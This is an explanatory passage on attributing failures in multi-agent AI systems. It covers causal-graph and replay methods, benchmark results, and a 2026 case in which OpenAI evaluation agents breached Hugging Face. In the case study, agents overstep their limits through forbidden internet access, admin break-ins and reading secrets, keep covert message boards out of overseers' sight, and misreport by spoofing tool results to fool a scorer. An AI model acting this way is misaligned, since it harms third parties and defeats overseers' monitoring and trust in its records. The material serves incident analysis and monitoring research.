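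A trace already contains some edges, the links from each span to its parent. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, the recording software sets these links through wrappers around the agent's functions. But if an orchestrator calls C and then R, both spans have the orchestrator's span as their parent, so no parent link shows that R reviewed C's patch. Software has to get that edge from a message identifier or infer it from the text.

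The edges in a graph can therefore rest on very different evidence:

| Edge | Basis | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | A parent, message or data identifier | One operation called another, or passed it something |
| Inferred | Similar text, close timestamps or a language model's judgment | A possible influence that someone should check |
| Tested | Reruns in which someone changed the earlier event | Changing the earlier event changes the later one |

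### Cut paths and false edges

If the collector loses c1, the record of C receiving the task, the edge from p1 to c1 disappears and the backward search stops at c2. The search then returns only C's steps, with no warning that the result is incomplete. If the incident began when P omitted the approval rule, that step is missing from the candidates, and only C appears responsible.

Vector clocks would repair this path. The clock of c2, [1,2,0], counts P's first event, p1, so the software can connect p1 to c2 without the record between them.

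A lost record can also create a false edge. In the approved run, the record of R's approval, r2, never reaches the collector, but C's record of receiving the approval, c3, arrives at 15.0. If the records have no message identifiers, the software may match c3 with the latest earlier message to C. The only such message in the log is p1, so the graph shows the approval coming from P. The software could avoid this error by allowing only one receipt per message, since p1 is already matched with c1. But if c1 is also missing, this rule doesn't prevent the false edge.

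Until c3 arrives, step 2 also connects c2 directly to c4, so the two runs have the same graph, just as they have the same log.

### A test on synthetic runs

Wang tested AgentTrace on 550 synthetic runs with 8 to 15 actions each. A program inserted one bug into each run and carried its effects forward to a visible error. AgentTrace ranked the faulty step first in 94.9% of runs, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4, a 2023 model given the whole log. AgentTrace took 0.12 seconds per run and GPT-4 took 8.3 seconds.

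Most of this accuracy came from a step's position in the run. Position features alone ranked the right step first in 87.3% of runs, compared with 34.5% for features of the graph's structure, such as how many edges leave a step. The program had placed 60% of the bugs at step 2 or 3, so a method could do well by suspecting early steps. Wang argues that early planning errors also do disproportionate damage in real systems, but the benchmark can't confirm this because its author chose where to put the bugs.

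The published formula doesn't fully explain the result either. It averages four position features. Two of them, a step's place in the log and one minus that place, always cancel out. In a run without branches or shortcuts, the other two, distance to the failure and depth in the graph, also cancel out, so every step gets the same position score. The 87.3% must therefore come from branches and shortcuts in the generated graphs, or from code that differs from the formula.

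The logs in this test were complete, and Wang lists accurate logging as an assumption that may not hold in live systems.

### Real failures in Who&When

Most tests on failures that were not deliberately injected use Who&When, a dataset introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled the agent teams for 126 of the runs, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system. Human experts labeled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best of the paper's three methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

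*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, a system that uses a language model to build the graph. The model divides the run into subtasks and sorts each agent's part into observations, thoughts, actions and results. It then draws edges between subtasks, between agents and between steps. Some edges represent the flow of data, such as a search result that a later step uses. Others are hypotheses about how an earlier mistake could explain a later one.

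The model also describes what a successful result for each subtask would look like. CHIEF goes through the subtasks from last to first, compares each result with that description, and narrows the search to particular agents and steps. For each suspicious step, it checks whether the error came from upstream. It drops errors that the agents later corrected.

Given the correct answer to the agents' task, CHIEF found the right step in 52.0% of the algorithm-generated runs and 29.3% of the hand-crafted ones. It beat all eight baselines on every measure except step accuracy in the hand-crafted runs, where a method called FAMAS reached 41.4%. FAMAS reruns each failed task repeatedly and compares the runs statistically, which took about 432,000 tokens per failure, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF. When CHIEF was not given the correct answer, its step accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs fell to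 45.6%.

Without the backward search and the final checks, a model given the graph still found the right step more often than a model that read the plain log. But on the hand-crafted runs, it named the right agent in only 37.9% of cases, down from 50.0%. The researchers suggest that the dense graph overloads the model, and they warn that edges the model invents can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

### How much the edges add

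Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of the graph's edges separately from the benefit of tidying the log in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They gave Claude Opus 5 the algorithm-generated runs in several forms, without the correct answers. Opus 5's content filter blocked one run, leaving 125.

| What the model received | Right step |
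|---|---|
| Raw log | 46.4% |
| Log with each agent's consecutive steps grouped together | 48.8% |
| The same groups with summaries and inferred edges | 52.0% |
| Adaptive graph, as one long text | 50.4% |
| Adaptive graph, with tools to explore it and the log | 55.2% |

In the adaptive version, one agent decides for each run what counts as a node and which edges to draw. A second agent checks the graph against the log. A third starts at a suspicious node and works backwards, but it may shift the blame to an earlier node only if the raw log confirms the edge between them. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4, the third agent answered from the graph alone, without checking the log, in only 1.6% of runs.

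The full system found 69 of the 125 steps, compared with 58 for the raw log. Neighboring rows differ by two to six runs, so their order could easily change on another benchmark. Weaker models gained much more, but mainly from the grouping, which involves no causal inference. The grouping raised Sonnet 4's score from 20.6% to 48.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 19.8% to 45.2%.

CHIEF also used DeepSeek-V3.2, and it scored 45.6%, almost the same as the model scored by reading the grouped log. The next table compares the methods when they had no access to the correct answer. Bakish and colleagues used CHIEF's released code to rerun it with Opus 5.

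| Method | Model | Algorithm-generated, agent | Algorithm-generated, step | Hand-crafted, agent | Hand-crafted, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Opus 5 | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.8% | 45.6% | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| CHIEF, rerun | Opus 5 | 64.3% | 45.2% | 51.7% | 19.0% |
| Adaptive graph | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.1% | 53.2% | 60.3% | 24.1% |
| Adaptive graph | Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

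With Opus 5, CHIEF found slightly fewer steps than the model did by reading the raw log. CHIEF's designers may have tuned its prompts to DeepSeek, so this result may not apply to causal graphs in general. But it suggests that newer models can work out from the log some of what a graph gave older models. Graphs may still help when there is a long delay between cause and effect. For failures that began at step 5 or later, the adaptive graph raised Sonnet 4's accuracy from 10.8% to 40.5%.

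*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentLocate, which does not use a causal graph. A language-model judge proposes an agent and a step as the source of the failure. Several evaluators then reread the log and vote on the proposal, with votes weighted by their stated confidence. The researchers fine-tune the judge on this feedback. They report that AgentLocate outperforms existing methods on Who&When and a second benchmark, but that neither the judge's first answer nor the evaluators' vote is accurate enough before the fine-tuning. All the evaluators read the same log and know the judge's proposal, so their agreement is weak evidence if the decisive record is missing.

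None of these tests involved lost, late or reordered records. The logs in Who&When omit each agent's inputs, which Chen and colleagues criticized, but they contain the outputs in the right order. CHIEF and AgentLocate also assume that only one agent acts at a time, so the order of the log shows which step came first. That assumption would not hold for agents that work in parallel.

### Problems with the answer key

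These accuracy figures measure agreement with the experts' labels, and some labels are debatable. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the raw logs of Who&When for one kind of crash and found that the model provider's content filter had rejected a request from the orchestrator in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs. In 25 of these, the script that ran the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had given, which a reader could mistake for an agent's answer.

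The benchmark attributes 4 of those 25 failures to the orchestrator and the other 21 to another agent, usually the one that browses the web. These labels could be right if an earlier mistake had already made the run certain to fail. But a detector that correctly reported the crash would get no credit.

The same researchers had a language model, Claude, read 95 failed runs in full, 88 of them from Who&When, and record the step where each error entered, which is close to the origin step as defined here. In 40 of the 88 runs, Claude chose the same step as the human experts. In 37 it chose an earlier one, often because a plan already contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on. In such cases, a backward search that continued to the true origin would be marked wrong against the experts' labels.

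People can also disagree about a failure without anyone being mistaken. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces *MP-Bench*, a benchmark in which several annotators independently mark every step they think contributed to the failure. The benchmark keeps the share of annotators who marked each step, so a method can get credit for finding a step that only some of them marked. That would suit the case in which C misreads R's comment as an approval.

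In 68 of the study's 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

This suggests that a detector reading the whole log could catch many failures early, but the study doesn't test that. The annotating model had the information that every run had failed, so it could look for contradictions with hindsight. Successful runs may contain just as many contradictions, but the study includes no successful runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often a detector would raise false alarms. Wang, Wen and colleagues didn't have people annotate the same runs for comparison, and they expect that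 a human check would change some of the error-type labels.

### Comparing agents' reports with the operating system's records

An agent's log may show that it requested a command, but not that the command ran. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) adds operating-system records, which can show which processes ran, which files changed and which network connections opened. These records usually don't name the agent responsible, so ExecWeave must match them to the agent's log.

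When an agent's log contains a command, ExecWeave looks for processes that started soon afterwards with a matching program name or matching arguments. The search lasts up to 3 seconds and ends sooner if the log shows the command's result or another command. If exactly one process matches, ExecWeave draws an edge and marks it as inferred and not causal. If none or several match, it draws no edge rather than picking the closest candidate, because a wrong edge could attribute one agent's actions to another.

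ExecWeave also counts occurrences and records separately for each edge. If a process opens a file 17 times, the edge has an occurrence count of 17. If the collector receives 17 copies of one tool call's record, the occurrence count is 1 and the record count is 17. The two copies of c4, which share a call identifier, would therefore count as one deployment with two records.

Wong and Chen tested the matching rule on artificial event streams. When several processes matched, ExecWeave made no link, as intended, whereas a rule that chose the nearest process made false links. But when they removed the true process and left one other that matched, ExecWeave linked the command to the wrong process. A much simpler rule, which compared only the program's path, did equally well, so the tests don't show that ExecWeave's more elaborate matching is worthwhile.

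A calculation shows how much damage missing records can do to this rule. Suppose C and another agent start the same program at about the same time, and the monitor detects each process with an independent probability of 70%. The outcomes for C's command are:

| Processes detected | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 49% | Abstains |
| Only C's | 21% | Correct link |
| Only the other agent's | 21% | False link |
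| Neither | 9% | Abstains |

Half of the links would be false. With complete records, ExecWeave would always abstain here, but the missing records hide the ambiguity, so it would add false links instead.

A detection rate of 70% is realistic for short commands. ExecWeave's portable monitor checks the list of running processes at intervals and can miss a process that starts and ends between two checks. Wong and Chen measured this with 30 trials per setting:

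| Typical process lifetime | Time between checks | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 |

Monitoring also slowed the test programs, with a median increase in running time of 408.8% for the shortest workload (from about 0.09 to 0.47 seconds) and 62.3% for the longest (from 4.1 to 6.7 seconds). The workloads created many files and processes, so an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a language model might slow down less. The only test with real agents was a single run, in which ExecWeave connected the agents' records to the process they ran in.

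AgentSight, an earlier system that Wong and Chen describe as the closest to theirs, also combines the two sources. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running monitoring programs inside the operating system's core, to observe both an agent's traffic with its language model and the effects on the machine. It responds to events as they occur, so it shouldn't have the gaps left by checking at intervals. ExecWeave's portable monitor also runs on Windows and macOS, and its graph labels each edge with the kind of evidence behind it. Wong and Chen didn't test the two systems against each other and don't claim theirs is better.

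### Testing an edge by replay

The direct way to test whether P's message caused the unapproved deployment is to add the missing rule to the message, rerun the agents and see whether C still deploys without approval. But in an ordinary rerun, the language models may make different choices from the start, so C might ask for approval for a reason unrelated to the added rule.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built SymTrace to hold the earlier part of a run fixed. SymTrace records every request to a model or tool along with its result. It stores a graph of which events depended on which and, separately, the order of events, since the same graph can fit several orders. To replay a run, it restarts the agents and answers their requests with the recorded results up to a chosen step. From there on, the models and tools respond live.

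The researchers collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems working on web tasks. They first replayed each failure three times without changing anything, and compared this with rerunning the whole task:

| Measure | Full rerun | SymTrace replay |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure in a single attempt | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| Same failure in all three attempts | 41.42% | 52.43% |

The gain was larger when SymTrace could hold more of the run fixed. It was 9.8 percentage points when two or three events came before the chosen step and 25.7 points when at least nine did. Two or three events came before the step in 71% of cases. A language model judged whether two failures were the same. The researchers checked 72 of its judgments and found five errors and three unclear cases.

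About one unchanged replay in five therefore didn't reproduce the failure. If an operator changes P's message and C doesn't deploy in one replay, this could be chance. Three such replays in a row would be much better evidence, because if attempts are independent and unchanged replays miss the failure 19.22% of the time, the probability of three misses in a row is 0.1922³, or about 0.7%. An operator should also replay the unchanged run several times for comparison, because some failures are less stable than others.

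A successful outcome doesn't prove that a change repaired the original fault. One task asked how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, and the agents failed because the web pages they read didn't contain the data. In a full rerun, they still didn't find the data but guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and the benchmark accepted the answer. Success was also unstable. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

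SymTrace can also help with repairs. A program looked for suspicious steps, such as repeated actions or conflicts with the task's instructions, then replayed the run up to that point and told the agents what to correct. One such attempt repaired 20.15% of the failures, compared with 3.73% when replaying to a random step and 6.90% for up to three full reruns. The random-step replays included no advice, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from finding the right step. Other systems use replay for diagnosis. REFLECT, as *TelemetrySuffBench* describes it, tests each suspected cause by replaying the run with a correction specific to that cause.

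A lost record can produce a false path in a graph search, but it should stop a replay, because SymTrace compares each request with the next recorded one and stops if they differ. The operator then learns where the log is incomplete but can't test anything later in the run. Replay also requires the full content of each request and result, which many logs omit, and external services must be in the same state as in the original run. In one SymTrace replay, a Wikipedia request that had originally succeeded failed because the site was limiting requests. The tools are live after the chosen step, so an operator who replays the unapproved run must connect C to a test copy of the deployment tool, or C may deploy the patch again.

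## Case reports of incidents involving AI agents in 2026

In most tests so far, researchers knew in advance that a run had failed, but in a real incident someone first has to notice that something is wrong. An unusually well-documented example is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from July 11 to 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were the likely source.

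Two detailed reports appeared on August 26. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the company's own investigation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but the agents downloaded software from the same internal store, Artifactory, and began leaving messages for each other there. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, so they looked for ways to cheat. Some concluded that Hugging Face held useful information.

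### Who noticed what, and when

The message boards began on May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents soon found it and added their own notes. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the board around May 26, along with instances of forbidden internet access. The company doesn't explain how the team responded.

On June 26, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. On July 4, the agents sent so many requests that Artifactory went down. Responders investigated and, on July 5, found the administrator-level break-in. They rebuilt Artifactory and blocked the route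 the agents had used. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8.

A Hugging Face server first returned internal data to an agent on July 11. Over the next two days, agents ran code on 41 of the company's production workers, which process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's own AI tools did much of the work of detecting and analyzing the intrusion.

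On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. The activity came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the evaluations five and a half hours after the alarm, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys.

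The delays below come from the dates and times in the two reports (all times are UTC):

| Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First message on the board, May 12 | An internal team observes board activity, around May 26 | About 2 weeks |
| Administrator access, June 26, 20:15 | Alarm about the network scan, June 27 | At most 28 hours |
| Administrator access, June 26, 20:15 | Responders find the break-in, July 5 | About 9 days |
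| Internet access after the rebuild, July 8, 00:06 | Next alarm that OpenAI reports, July 19, 12:03 | 11.5 days |
| First internal data from Hugging Face, July 11, 04:38 | Hugging Face locks the agents out, July 13 | 2 to 3 days |
| First internal data from Hugging Face, July 11, 04:38 | OpenAI connects the attack with its agents, July 20 | About 9 days |
| Alarm at OpenAI, July 19, 12:03 | Responders begin stopping the evaluations, 17:37 | 5.5 hours |

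### Matching two companies' records

Hugging Face could detect the attack from its own records but couldn't identify the source. It reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to the security vendor Elastic. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it hadn't determined which language model the agents used, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. The agents' instructions and reasoning were in OpenAI's records.

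The two companies' logs shared no trace identifier, but stolen credentials linked them. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion into its systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI doesn't report when Hugging Face found the address, so it's unclear whether Hugging Face could have identified the source sooner.

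### Why discovery took so long

From July 8 to 19, OpenAI had transcripts in which agents openly discussed the attack, but nobody examined them. The discussion was in the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI already had software that scans chains of thought for signs of misconduct, but had used it mainly on internal coding agents and less on research workloads such as this one.

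OpenAI claims that its current monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgment after studying the incident and gives no false-alarm rate. The evaluations involved at least tens of thousands of agents, and if the software flagged 1% of 20,000 harmless runs, it would raise 200 false alarms. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false, so whether this rule is workable will depend on the false-alarm rate.

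Between July 16 and 20, Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack and OpenAI held the transcripts of the agents that had carried it out, but nobody had connected the two. An alarm about a different attack led OpenAI to the connection, so OpenAI might have taken longer to find it if its agents had stopped on July 13.

In late June, the alarm sounded within 28 hours, and responders connected the scan with the right evaluation and found the message board. Staff then let the run continue. When responders dealt with the outage a week later, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the board or its significance. A more complete log or a better detector would probably not have helped here. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as both missing warning signs and failing to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that some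 early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Two of the delays remain unexplained. The internal team may not have reported what it observed in May, or may have reported it to someone who didn't act. OpenAI's timeline doesn't include the hour when Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion, so it's unclear how much of the two to three days before the lockout was spent detecting the attack and how much stopping it.

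Missing records don't seem to have caused any of these delays, but they later made it harder for investigators to establish what the agents had done.

### Reconstructing the actions of 1,200 agents

Wijk and colleagues worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts. Agents posted each message by creating a folder in Artifactory named with the message. They began these names with "zz", probably because their tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which would put messages first. The investigators used this prefix to pick out about 1.2 million of the 20 million entries. They checked the rest with an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

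Most of the 1.2 million entries were pieces of files, because names were too short to hold a whole file. The investigators wrote pattern-matching rules to reassemble the files and sort the messages. For July 7 to 13, the result was:

| Kind of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Pieces of 5,161 files | 972,978 |
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination, such as "hold" or "go" | 3,810 |
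| Automated logs | 3,115 |
| Uncategorized | 75,169 |

The figure of over 70,000 messages and files comes from this. Counting each entry as a message would have given more than 1.1 million.

The pieces of a file usually had numbers, so the investigators could tell when some were missing. Of the 5,855 files in the whole copy, they decoded 4,489 and classified the other 1,366 as incomplete or corrupted. As with lost log records, the numbering doesn't show why a piece is missing, and the agent may have stopped partway through sending the file.

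The messages were hard to understand without their context, so the investigators traced them to the agents that wrote and read them. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, they drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the agent that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

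OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found by searching for the board's name. Some were already in the first set. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, six to an agent but not an action, and one to neither. They concluded that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Because the sample was only 100 messages, sampling error alone means the share with a traceable action could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

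The investigators also used the larger set to correct earlier mistakes. They had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that coordinated hundreds of others.

This test compares two sets of records, so it can't reveal activity that is missing from both. Some agents also communicated outside the main board, either elsewhere in Artifactory or through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorized communication within Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate consistent with their evidence but didn't check it carefully.

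### Estimating when each action happened

The transcripts recorded each agent's actions in order but gave times only for the start and end. To place the actions of different agents on one timeline, Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent learned the time, for example by running a command that displays the date. They estimated the times in between by assuming the steps were evenly spaced.

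The method was tested by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbors. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. The true errors are probably larger, because the test mostly covers stretches where agents checked the time often.

Time estimates accurate to within five minutes are good enough to plot activity by the hour, but not to establish which of two agents acted first when their actions were close together. The investigators had this problem when they tried to work out when agents first falsified tool results. One case seemed to predate the message board, and they suspect a misplaced record, a wrong time estimate or a misclassified event. They had better evidence of order when they could match the agent that wrote a message with the agent that read it.

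### Lost and false records

Some transcripts ended too early, and others had gaps because an agent's container, the isolated environment in which it ran, had reset to an earlier state. A reset erased the recent part of the transcript but left the messages on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from one agent that had gone through such a reset, and in its reasoning it remarked on messages under its own name that it didn't remember sending. Like the late record of C receiving R's approval, the surviving messages let the investigators infer events missing from the transcript. The investigators estimate that resets removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board.

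The transcripts also contained messages that no agent posted. When the investigators counted messages from the transcripts instead of the board, they got about 110,000. They attribute most of the excess to failed attempts, such as messages that exceeded the length limit. Another 2% to 10% were probably duplicates, which the software counted twice because it hadn't matched the message's writer with its reader.

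The agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify them. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent made a tool call appear to return a false result. One agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Their search missed at least one agent that they already knew had done this, so the real number is probably higher.

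These agents had interfered with the software around their tools. That software's records are normally better evidence than an agent's own account. To catch such falsification, an operator would need records from a system the agents couldn't reach, such as an operating-system monitor outside their containers.

The two reports seem to disagree about the extent of the tampering. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both can be right if the graders and monitors read logs other than those transcripts, or if OpenAI hadn't observed the cases that Wijk and colleagues found.

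Agents may also have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on July 20. Wijk and colleagues found agents that had tried to delete or edit messages, but found none that had succeeded by July 13. Agents gained administrator access again on July 19. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board in a way that matters, but they can't rule it out.

### Using AI to investigate AI

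Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read in six days. Wijk and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol search them for specified behaviors, such as attacks on Hugging Face or attempts to deceive people, and write up what it found. They spent about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI and checked selected passages by hand.

The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One analysis left out a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that the description was deceptive.

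GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, in a sense, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident they would have caught any. The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack comes from the model's classifications, so it is less certain than the number of entries on the board.

### Why the agents attacked

The reports agree on most of what the agents did but differ on why. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the benchmark's tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to reject any they hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

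The origin of the behavior is even harder to settle. One possible cause is that some tasks were impossible. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Another possible cause is training. When OpenAI reread old chains of thought after the incident, it found that agents had earned rewards for getting around restrictions, and that this behavior became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. An investigator who traced the July records backwards, as a causal graph does, would not find this cause because it lies in earlier runs.

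### What the case can't settle

OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, which covered June 26 to July 13 and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the July 19 attack, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the text, but Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They also acknowledge having considered that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

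Most of the delays in the table therefore rest on OpenAI's account alone. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, and Hugging Face's records support the date of the lockout. But OpenAI, which failed to act on the message board, is the only public source on who knew about it in May and June.

The delays also may not be typical of agents that customers use. The agents in this case were taking a test without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. They ran in very large numbers, and one of the two models was an unusually persistent internal prototype. In preliminary tests after the incident, a review system from OpenAI's coding product flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it reviewed. OpenAI chose those runs from a known attack, so the result doesn't show how quickly the system would detect an unfamiliar one.

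The public learned of this case because the agents harmed another company, which disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI did. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, but incidents that stay inside one company are easier to keep private. Published cases also leave out incidents that nobody has noticed, so an average detection time calculated from them will be too short.
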